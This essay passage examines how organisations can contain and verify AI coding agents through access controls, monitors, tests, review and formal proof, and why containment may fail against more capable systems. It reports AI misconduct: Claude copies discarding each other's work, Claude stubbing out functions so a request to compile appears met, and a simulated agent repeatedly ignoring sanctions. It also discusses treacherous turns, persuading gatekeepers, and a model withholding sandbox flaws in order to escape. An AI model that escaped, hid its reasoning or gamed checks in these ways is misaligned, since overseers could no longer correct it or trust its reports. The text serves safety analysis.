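Nadella supports having models test and verify each other, but he thinks a company that relies on this alone will get into trouble. It can end up with a model running inside orchestration software and watched by another model, and be unable to explain any of the three. He calls these "nested black boxes". The company has no good way to check the watching model's reports, and using a third model to check them would only add another model it cannot explain.

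He therefore wants ordinary, predictable software outside the model to control what the model can access and do. He also wants models to show their reasoning in readable text, and calls this non-negotiable. But he grants that the text is not dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

A year and a half earlier, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind had singled out monitoring as particularly important because it stands to benefit as AI improves. A list of permissions does not improve in the same way. A model can read commands as fast as AI coders issue them and still apply the kind of flexible judgment that used to require a person.

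This is a good reason to expect better monitors, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Progress in AI improves the AI coder as well as the monitor, and a company that insists on a weak, trusted monitor chooses to let it lag behind. People also may not be able to understand a better monitor. In its 2026 plan, DeepMind already expects that reading a model's written reasoning will stop being enough as models learn to hide it or to reason without visible text. Monitors would then have to rely on the model's behaviour and perhaps on its inner workings.

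In practice the two positions overlap a great deal, since DeepMind also wants access controls. They differ over what to fall back on, and Nadella's controls have their own weakness as a fallback, which is that they are crude. A permission can let the AI coder restart the invoice program, but judging whether the ninth restart of the night is part of a sensible repair takes a person or a model that understands the repair.

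Flynn's plans for access control may blur the line further. Companies usually tie permissions to a person's role, so a receptionist can't do what a systems administrator can. Flynn told Kahn that this breaks down when one agent does the work of many roles and it is no longer clear on whose behalf. He wants permissions that change with the task, so an agent might be allowed to open a database for one job and be refused a few minutes later for another. If a model decides what each task requires, the permission system will also contain a black box.

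### How far the comparison with employees holds

Supporters of this view draw confidence from the methods that organisations already use on people. Nadella writes that companies have refined these practices over decades, and Pistillo and colleagues say that the US government has dealt with human insiders successfully, though they also note that some insiders hid what they were doing for decades. Martin and Mercer, who have experience in the field, call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI. They describe personnel security as an immature discipline and say that many of its customs have little empirical support. There are solid reasons to limit access and keep good logs, but we can't assume that the full set of practices has a proven record, even with people.

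Some of the measures in the package apply only loosely to a model. An employer can check a job applicant's identity, work history and criminal record. A model has no such history, though Martin and Mercer suggest that test results and published descriptions of how it was made could serve as a sort of CV. They add that most known human insiders became disloyal after they were hired. A model might have a harmful tendency from the start, or acquire one later through an upgrade or changes to its instructions. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model over a weekend, the hospital in effect has a new employee under the old name and should test the new model.

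A bigger problem arises when an AI coder's work is reviewed by a copy of itself. Having a second person review someone's work is useful because most people are honest. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* considers it very unlikely that even a tenth of an AI company's staff are spies. If one in a hundred is, a disloyal engineer whose work goes to a randomly chosen colleague has a 99% chance of getting an honest review. But if the hospital has a second copy of its AI coder review the first copy's work, both have the same training and may well have the same fault, so in the worst case the review adds nothing.

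Using models from different developers, as Nadella recommends and as Martin and Mercer do too, should help with this. It is hard to say how much, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may share some faults.

Redwood Research also describes ways in which an AI coder is easier to guard against than a disloyal employee. A company can control what the AI sees and stop its copies from communicating with each other, whereas employees go home, talk to whomever they like and use the internet unwatched. The company can also repeat a test many times on a model that has no memory of the earlier runs, which it can't do with an employee. And if it catches one copy misbehaving, it learns something about all of them, whereas catching one spy reveals little about the others.

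An AI coder can do more than a disloyal human employee before anyone responds. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 corporate security chiefs by Trellix, a security vendor, in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours. Trellix has an interest in alarming figures, but if this one is right, an AI coder that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 5,400 in that time. A person working by hand would probably issue a few hundred. This is why DeepMind measures its monitors partly by their time to respond, and why delayed review is acceptable only for actions that somebody can undo.

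### Punishment and pay

Besides using cameras and passwords, employers pay people, promote those who do well, and can dismiss or sue anyone who misbehaves. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all be less effective on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act faster and on a larger scale than people can.

An AI coder has no wage to lose and no career to protect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that sanctions change human conduct by acting on a person's body, assets and feelings, and that an AI agent has none of these in the conventional sense. This is also a small advantage, because an AI coder won't sabotage the hospital's billing system out of resentment over a missed promotion.

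Punishment can fail to change an AI agent's behavior. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), AI agents lived in a simulated society with rules and sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. But Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated each report against it as more conflict. This is thin evidence about AI agents in general, but it suggests that a penalty has little effect on a model unless the penalty interferes with something the model is trying to achieve.

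*How to Count AIs* (2026) builds a more hopeful argument on the same point. A competent AI should refrain from a bad act if the sanction would set back its goal by more than the act would advance it. But the sanction has to fall on the AI that did wrong, because penalizing a different AI won't deter it. For example, if the hospital suspends one session of its AI coder, it is unclear what, if anything, the next session loses.

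The remaining possibility is a model that obeys rules without any threat. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that comply with the law even where no sanction exists, because they treat it as binding on them. Such compliance would be very valuable, but it is a form of alignment, and the hospital put its controls in place in case alignment had failed.

The people around the AI coder still respond to incentives. Courts and regulators can hold the hospital or its suppliers liable, although Martin and Mercer note that people do not yet agree on who should answer for what an AI does. Fear of a lawsuit might persuade the hospital's managers to set the permissions carefully, but it will not restrain the AI coder itself. The permissions, the monitor and the person on duty have to do that.

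## The view that the code should be judged, whoever wrote it

A date filter that drops the invoices of 31 March does the same damage whether its author was careless, bribed or misaligned. Supporters of verification therefore think the hospital should spend less effort working out what its AI coder might want and more checking the code it delivers. With good enough checks, the hospital could use code from an author it doesn't trust at all.

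Open-source projects already work partly this way. Their maintainers, who decide which changes go in, accept code from strangers every day. But they also go by reputation, which an attacker can exploit. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. The contributor who planted it had done useful work for about two years and had become a maintainer. Freund only noticed because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long.

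A check that is good enough for an honest colleague's code may be too weak for an AI coder's. The usual checks, from weakest to strongest, are tests, automatic analysis, human review and mathematical proof. The order is rough, since an analysis tool can settle some narrow questions that a tired reviewer would get wrong.

### Tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct answer. To test the date filter, the hospital could put an invoice from 14:30 on 31 March into the trial database, ask for March's invoices and check that this one appears. If it does, the filter works for that invoice, and programmers assume that it also works for similar ones. That assumption is usually right when any bugs in the code are honest mistakes.

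The assumption is much less safe if the author may want the code to fail. It is also impossible to try every input. A computer that tests a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try every input to a function that takes a single 64-bit number.

Still, tests can support a surprising amount of AI-written code. The best public example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that Claude Code is built on. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the program from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. That estimate may be too low, because a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than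 two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is describing his employer's product.

Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, an unusual advantage that let them run the tests unchanged on the new version. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform and after checking by hand that the tests were actually running.

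The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't. For example, Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the old version had room for 8.4 million. The translation contained a placeholder value that cut this to about 270,000. Every test passed, but real projects then ran into the limit. Another regression came from a line of code that ran in the debugging version but was missing from the version users get.

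Nineteen regressions in about a million new lines is a good result, especially as the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. The team has since repaired all 19 and added more checks, including a program that continuously feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers (the parts that read files). After 100 billion runs, that program had led to around 15 proposed fixes. But all of this is evidence about mistakes, and it shows little about how the tests would do against an author trying to get something past them.

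For a new feature there is usually no such test suite, and the AI coder writes the tests along with the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy way to catch worthless tests, which is to run them on the old program first. If a test for the date filter passes before the filter exists, it isn't testing the filter. The hospital should also keep its existing tests where the AI coder can't change or delete them unnoticed, since otherwise a deleted test will look like one that passed.

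Ordinary tests also tend to check whether a program does what it should, and rarely check whether an attacker can make it do anything else. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI coders on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects, with separate tests for function and security. An AI coder using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. The researchers had picked requests on which human programmers had already introduced a vulnerability, so the security figure overstates the danger in everyday work. The gap between the two figures is more useful, because a team that ran only the functional tests would have accepted most of the insecure code.

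Sumner's project also ran into a danger that no check on finished code covers. Minutes after the main translation began, copies of Claude started running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Later, some of Bun's own tests used so much memory and disk space that Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system impose limits, but the machine still crashed several times.

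### Automatic analysis

An analysis tool examines code without running it. It might trace the dates a clerk types into the new boxes and warn if they go straight into the database query, because an attacker could then type part of a query instead of a date. For the patterns it is built to detect, such a tool can cover every input at once, which no test can do.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every other program. Every analysis tool must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. Somebody also has to specify what a tool should look for. A tool that searches for common security holes will not detect that a filter omits the last day of the month, because that is a fault only if the filter is meant to include that day.

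Some of the narrow guarantees are very valuable, though. Many of Bun's old crashes happened because the program used memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects ordinary code that does this. Programmers can bypass some of the compiler's protection inside blocks marked "unsafe". About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks, largely because Bun relies on libraries written in older languages. A reviewer worried about memory errors can start with those 27,000 lines instead of all 780,000.

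Veracode, which sells code analysis tools, used one to grade AI-written code for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It gave more than 100 models 80 short tasks, each of which a programmer could complete securely or insecurely. The models chose an insecure way 45% of the time. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked more often, but it was no more secure. Veracode has a commercial interest in finding insecure code. Its tasks also focus on places where vulnerabilities are common, so the figure does not mean that 45% of AI-written programs are insecure. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the result fits the way developers train models, because rewarding them for code that works does little to make the code secure.

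### Whether a maintainer would accept it

A human reviewer can check things that tests and analysis tools mostly can't, such as whether anybody wanted the change and whether the next programmer will understand it. Lu and colleagues cite METR experiments in which AI-written changes did well on a benchmark's tests but were often not good enough for human maintainers.

Their own benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to measure acceptance directly. Cognition, which sells an AI coder called Devin, produced it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse a change (blockers) and some lesser signs of quality. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining points it earns. Programs and language models apply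 these criteria to each solution.

In one task, the model had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines the old way. Users would see the same text, so no test of the program's present behaviour would catch the problem. The maintainer treats it as a blocker because if somebody later changes where warnings go, part of each long message will end up in the wrong place.

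The second version of FrontierCode came out in October 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Grok 4.7, the next in Cognition's comparison of eight models, scored 28.6%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

The share of solutions a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores, because a solution without blockers can still lose points for style. Opus 5.5 therefore produced something mergeable in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The tasks are also hard and their instructions deliberately short, so a well-described date filter should go better.

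Models often fail by doing only what the request says. Cognition gives the example of a user who reports a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug. It expects a thorough AI coder to fix both. The hospital's billing program might have one query for the invoice screen and another for the printed report, and a clerk who asks for a March filter probably wants it applied to both.

Human review also proved imperfect in this exercise. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the real project had proposed, and closer checking often found subtle cases that the project's version had missed. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in a project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The benchmark's judgments are probably more reliable than everyday review, but they rest on more than 40 hours of expert work per task, which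 nobody spends on a change like a date filter.

### The load on reviewers

On 21 October 2026, nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 changes, about 135 each, into Copilot Cowork, which carries out office tasks for its users. If they had spent eight hours only reading those changes, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while people concentrated on the riskier ones and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed, rather than trying to read everything.

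Large rewrites pose the same problem in fewer, bigger pieces. GitHub replaced the software that runs its Copilot agent with a Rust version written mostly by AI coders. The new version has 800,000 lines, according to Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Toub directed most of the work himself over about three and a half months. It took roughly three weeks of his own time and $120,000 of model use, according to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*.

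The team replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 pull requests, and ran the existing end-to-end tests against the new code throughout, as Downie recounts in *Making the migration affordable* (2026). The average pull request would have contained about 6,250 new lines. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful reading, one reviewer would need more than 12 hours for each pull request and 1,600 hours for all 128. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

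Reading Bun's million new lines at the same speed would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner read "a lot of the code" himself, side by side with the original, and otherwise relied on AI reviewers. Two of them, also copies of Claude, examined each piece of work. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught some serious faults in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. As part of his own review, Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching what they should.

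Claude Code has used the new Bun since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison searched his copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. Claude Code's permission rules therefore now run on top of a program that Claude translated and that people may have read only in part. Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. But in this case the AI coder and the software that restrains it are no longer fully separate, which matters to anyone who wants to keep them apart.

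Ordinary companies face a milder version of this. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported on more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, and their review times rose by 91%. These teams may differ from others in ways besides AI use. Still, reviewers would probably slow down if they had twice as many changes to review.

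The usual answer is to let machines check everything and have people review only what the machines flag. Suppose an organisation's AI coders propose 10,000 changes a day and the automatic checks flag 1% of them. Reviewing those 100 changes at half an hour each would take 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven people. A large company could easily staff this. If the checks flagged 5%, the company would need more than 30 reviewers and would probably start to question whether each change needed half an hour.

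Finding enough reviewers is easier than catching the faults that the checks miss. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 changes contain a serious fault, and that the checks flag five of those. The other five go in without human review. The reviewers find only one real fault in every 20 cases, so they are at risk of the same approval fatigue that makes people click through permission prompts. Hiring more reviewers helps only with the flagged cases. Catching the other faults requires better automatic checks, and whether another model can supply them depends on how far anyone can trust that model as a reviewer.

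### Proof

A mathematical proof removes the need to choose which inputs to test. The programmer writes a specification in a formal language, then the code, then a step-by-step argument that the code meets the specification. A program called a proof checker checks whether each step follows from fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the code meets the specification for every input the specification covers, including dates nobody thought to test.

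There is good evidence that this works in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing one compiler, CompCert, whose developers had proved its central parts correct. They found no errors in the proved parts, though they did find some in the unproved parts early on.

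Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for almost everyone. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, in *seL4* (2009), reported a proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years. It also assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly, and its guarantee depends on those assumptions being true.

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) explained how to use proofs when a program's author is a stranger. For example, an operating system might accept small add-ons that sort network traffic, and a bad one could corrupt the whole machine.

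1. The host (the system that will run the code) publishes a safety policy. For example, an add-on may read only the traffic passed to it, and may write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The author supplies the add-on together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host works out from the add-on itself a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the add-on obeys the policy.
4. A small checker on the host confirms that the supplied proof really proves this formula. If it does, the host runs the add-on. If it doesn't, the host refuses.

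The author can't gain by cheating, because a false proof must contain a step that breaks the rules, and the checker will find it. If somebody alters the add-on afterwards, the host will normally derive a different formula, and the old proof won't fit it. If the proof still fits, the altered add-on is also safe. The host therefore doesn't need a signature or any knowledge of the author.

This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one, just as solving a sudoku is harder than checking a solution. It avoids the main weakness of a weak but trusted reviewer, because a proof checker doesn't have to understand the code. The checker can be small enough for people to examine line by line, and unless it has a flaw, a cleverer author can't get a false proof past it. Most other safeguards get weaker as AI coders improve, but this one takes less effort to use because a better AI coder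 finds proofs more easily.

But the host verifies only that the add-on obeys the policy. An add-on can stay within its own memory and still throw away the wrong traffic.

### AI-written proofs

Proof-carrying code requires its author to supply a proof, which is tedious, and for most of its history few human authors were willing to do it. AI coders have started to write these proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether general-purpose models could write both the code and the proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to automatic tools, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to spell out more of the reasoning.

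These figures date from September 2025, when the field was moving fast. On the easier task of adding missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the programs were small, and each came with a ready-made specification.

Work on larger programs has followed. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison. Morrison had Claude translate zlib, a compression library that a huge number of programs use, into Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, which no number of tests could establish.

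If the cost of proofs keeps falling, most of the old economic argument against them will go away, but somebody will still have to specify what to prove.

### The specification problem

Sorting is the standard illustration. Suppose a specification requires only that no item in the output be greater than the one after it. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept the program.

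The usual repair is to require the same items as in the input, each the same number of times. The counting matters, since otherwise a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. For an input list *a* and an output list *b*, the full specification is:

- *bᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ₊₁* for every neighbouring pair in *b*;
- for every value *v*, the number of times *v* occurs in *b* equals the number of times it occurs in *a*.

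This closes the gap for a list of numbers, because exactly one output meets both conditions. But the specification still doesn't limit how long the program may take or forbid it from sending a copy of the list somewhere. And if the items are invoices sorted by date, two invoices from the same day can come out in either order, which may matter to the clerk.

The zlib theorem, taken alone, has a similar gap. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it but save no space.

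Sumner ran into a less clear-cut version of this problem. He asked Claude to get every part of the new Bun to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the request as he had worded it. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Bun's tests would probably have caught the empty functions, but only because somebody had spent years writing down what those functions should do. People who grade models also have to guard against such shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions on the internet.

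A simple specification for the date filter is that an invoice appears if and only if its date falls between the two chosen dates, inclusive, but this leaves several questions open. The database may store times in Coordinated Universal Time, in which case an invoice issued in New York at nine in the evening on 31 March would be dated 1 April. An invoice may have one date for the treatment and another for the bill. The clerk may or may not want to see cancelled invoices. A proof tool can't settle these questions, so somebody at the hospital has to, and one benefit of writing a specification is that it forces them to decide.

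An AI coder can draft the specification too, but then a person has to read the draft with as much suspicion as the code, and the draft may not be much shorter. The top-level specification for seL4's 8,700 lines of code was about 4,900 lines. Reading the specification is still a better use of time than reading the code, since it describes what the system does and leaves out most of the detail about how. But a hospital with two overworked programmers probably has nobody who can read such a specification.

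### Which software is worth proving

The main objection to this view is that most software has no full specification and never will, because people find out what they want from a program by using it. Engineer's Codex says this of new products, where nobody can say in advance how a screen should "feel" or whether a feature should exist. Cognition similarly finds that models have become very good at following long, careful instructions but still struggle to work out what a user means and to respect limits that nobody mentioned. A proof doesn't help with this, because it can only cover requirements that somebody has written down.

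This is also why the Bun and Copilot rewrites are weaker evidence than they look. In a rewrite, the old program serves as the specification, and anyone can compare the two versions by running them side by side. A hospital that wants a new feature has no old version to compare with. Even in rewrites, Engineer's Codex warns, AI coders tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. In one of Bun's regressions, the new version crashed on a stray byte at the end of certain text data, which the old version had silently ignored.

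Supporters of proof reply that nobody needs to prove a whole billing program correct. They would prove only the small parts where a fault does the most harm and where people can say exactly what they want. Amazon did something like this with Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it has certain properties, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides one allowing it. The proof covers the model and not the production version, which is in Rust, so they also run both on millions of random inputs and compare the answers.

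The reply is strongest when the critical part is the containment itself. A permission check or a network proxy is small, and people can write down precisely what it should allow. Proofs could therefore make a sandbox more dependable even if most of the code produced inside it is never proved correct.

In the billing program, the hospital might ask for a proof of the rule that decides who can open a patient's account, and perhaps of the arithmetic that calculates each patient's bill. Everything else would still depend on tests and on somebody reading the changes. For the date filter, the hospital would probably do better to have a clerk compare the March list with the accounts department's total.

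## The view that containment fails against a more capable system

The people who design sandboxes, permission lists and reviews make mistakes. An AI coder that is much better than they are at finding mistakes will probably find some that they missed. Those who hold this view therefore expect containment to be fairly reliable for weak models, which couldn't do much harm anyway, and least reliable for the capable models that could do the most.

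The argument has three premises:

1. A useful system must affect the world. Somebody has to read its answers or run its code.
2. Every channel through which it does this has flaws, and so does every person or program guarding the channel.
3. A more capable system finds more of these flaws.

If all of this is true, containment protects less as capability grows, and anyone who relies on it alone becomes less safe with each new model. But the premises don't show how quickly the protection falls, or whether it has already fallen too far. The claim that containment will fail needs much more evidence than the claim that it can fail, and the two are easy to confuse.

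### From Vinge to Bostrom

Vinge (1993) made this argument decades before any system it might apply to existed. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly, which would give the prisoner almost two years to think for every minute that passes for the masters. Given a few years, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

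Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than his masters but is no cleverer, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to differ from ours in much deeper ways than speed. But the example assumes that the masters act on advice they can't check.

He also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Competition likewise favours an AI coder with network access over one in a sandbox with the network turned off.

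The philosopher David Chalmers concluded in a 2010 paper that "confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible." According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, he had earlier argued that people should create advanced AI inside simulated worlds, where they could watch it without letting it out. In the 2010 paper he called this an unattainable ideal, because people have to observe the simulated world to get anything from it, and as soon as they do, information leaks out and affects them. A system that understood its observers could use this to influence them, so they would also have to stop information about themselves from leaking in. Even the design of the simulated world might reveal something about them.

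Chalmers recommended trying containment anyway with early systems, since even imperfect isolation would give people some time to study them. He advised people to avoid communicating with these systems and to tell them as little as possible about humans. Developers have done the opposite with AI coders, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and exchange messages with people all day.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considered an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong explained that people could still fall for an oracle's traps or manipulation, or come to depend on it. He nevertheless called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs"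 and thought that people could add many layers of precaution.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. He classed containment as capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as distinct from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He warned that even a computer with no transmitter might send out radio signals. A metal enclosure would stop this, but he wondered how many equally subtle weaknesses nobody had thought of. Cutting the system off completely would make it useless, and in his view even that would fail once somebody looked at the system.

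Bostrom also thought that good behavior inside the box would be weak evidence that a system was safe. A system able to plan ahead might behave well while it was weak, then stop once it was strong enough that it no longer needed to. He called this change a treacherous turn. He concluded that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure".

Except for Vinge, the writers cited against containment all recommended some containment. Bostrom noted that physical confinement is easy to combine with other methods and unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. He thought its main disadvantage was that it makes the system less useful. He also worried that it might give people a false sense of security, but thought they could avoid this.

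Some readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* thought he had made the problem sound too hard. The science writer Brian Clegg, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on the book, wondered why people couldn't simply switch the AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called it an engineering problem and expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both remedies work only if somebody notices that something is wrong in time. Switching off an AI coder also leaves in place all the code it has already written.

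### The AI-box experiment

Much of the early debate was about whether an AI could persuade people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept meeting people who proposed putting an AI in sealed hardware, talking to it by text and refusing to release it whatever it wrote. In 2002 he began offering to test whether they would really refuse.

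He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum. After the second run, Yudkowsky published a fuller set of rules, which he had followed voluntarily on his own side:

- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.
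- The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but he may refuse for any reason or for none.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won the first two runs, with $10 and $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers had said beforehand that they couldn't imagine being persuaded. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more runs, which took place after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and stopped, saying he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

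The AI won three times out of five. Even if those five runs were a random sample, which they were not, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The secrecy rule stops people from reading the conversations and deciding they would have held out, but it also stops anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in.

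Yudkowsky's wins count against the claim he set out to test, that no words could persuade a determined person, but they don't show how often a trained guard would fail. A real superhuman system would be more persuasive than Yudkowsky and have far longer than two hours. On the other hand, his gatekeepers had little to lose by giving in, and each decided alone. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but did not have time to run it himself.

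For an AI coder, persuasion may not be the main worry. Approval fatigue can let a harmful request through without any argument.

### The argument since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, make an argument that barely depends on whether the AI is confined. They mainly claim that present methods grow an AI rather than design it, so it ends up with goals that nobody chose. If such an AI became much more capable than people, they expect it would win any conflict with us. They don't claim to know how it would win, just as someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win.

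Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that this wouldn't work with an AI strong enough to defeat its makers, because the first serious failure would be the last, and everything people had learned before it would come from weaker systems that might behave differently. They compare the problem to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and to computer security, where an opponent actively looks for the case the designer forgot.

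The companies that rely on containment now accept part of this view. Google DeepMind, for example, plans to tighten its safeguards as models improve. But the companies disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people can keep up with the models, and for how long.

### Can fail, or will fail

Few people dispute the first premise, that a useful system must affect the world, but systems differ enormously in how much they affect it. An oracle that may only answer yes or no is far less of a risk than an AI coder with a network connection and a company's passwords. The risk also depends on what people do with the answer. Bostrom pointed out that people could get useful proofs even from an oracle they distrusted. As with proof-carrying code, they could check the proofs with a program that can't be persuaded to accept a bad one.

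The second premise, that every channel and every keeper has flaws, is a good generalisation from experience, since people who set out to break into computer systems have usually succeeded. But the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel shows that engineers can rule out whole classes of flaw in a small program, as long as the hardware works as they assume. A flaw also matters only if the system can reach it from inside and use it before anybody reacts. The premise is better supported when the keepers are people, because nobody has proved that a person will always act correctly.

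The third premise is that a more capable system finds more flaws, but defenders can use capable systems too. Suppose this year's best model can find 16 of a sandbox's 20 serious flaws, and next year's can find those and three more. If the company has this year's model search the sandbox and fixes the flaws it finds, next year's model will still find three, and one may be enough for it to escape. The company could also have the new model search the sandbox before giving it any real work, but it would have to trust that model to report every flaw it found, and a misaligned model might withhold one.

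Defenders tend to lag a little behind the system they are trying to contain, and the danger depends on how far behind they are. This view conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues for ordinary safeguards on the assumption that people with AI help will stay roughly level with AI.

Adding barriers helps less than it seems to, because they may not fail independently. If three barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. If a single skill defeats all of them, the chance is closer to one in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable system to have such a skill. That is hard to rule out, but it is also hard to confirm because nobody has yet tried to confine a system that far outclasses its guards and all their tools. The break-ins of 2026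 showed that containment can fail with existing models, but not that it must fail with later ones.

In the essay *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, but not obvious, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one. What a system can do depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities, and people may still be able to change its surroundings when its abilities exceed their own. He therefore thinks limiting a system's options in this way deserves study even for superintelligence, and even if people also need some control over the system's goals.

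### Does it apply to a coder with a narrow task?

People who hold this view have mostly imagined a system with large ambitions that would gain a lot by getting out. The hospital's AI coder has a much smaller job. It works for perhaps an hour on invented invoices and hands over a short date filter, which a clerk can check against the accounts department's total. These limits would leave a brilliant model with hardly more opportunity than a mediocre one.

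But the model can do much more than this narrow job requires. The same model that adds two date boxes for the hospital may also write operating-system code for somebody else, and the hospital's virtual machine limits what the model can reach but doesn't make it less capable. The hospital is still betting that the virtual machine has no flaw the model can find. That seems a good bet for now, mainly because the model would also need a reason to look for one.

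Relying on containment gets riskier as the job grows. In the overnight repair of the invoice program, the AI coder already has access to the live database, so it can do damage without escaping. That would not require superhuman ability, only a fault that the person on duty misses.

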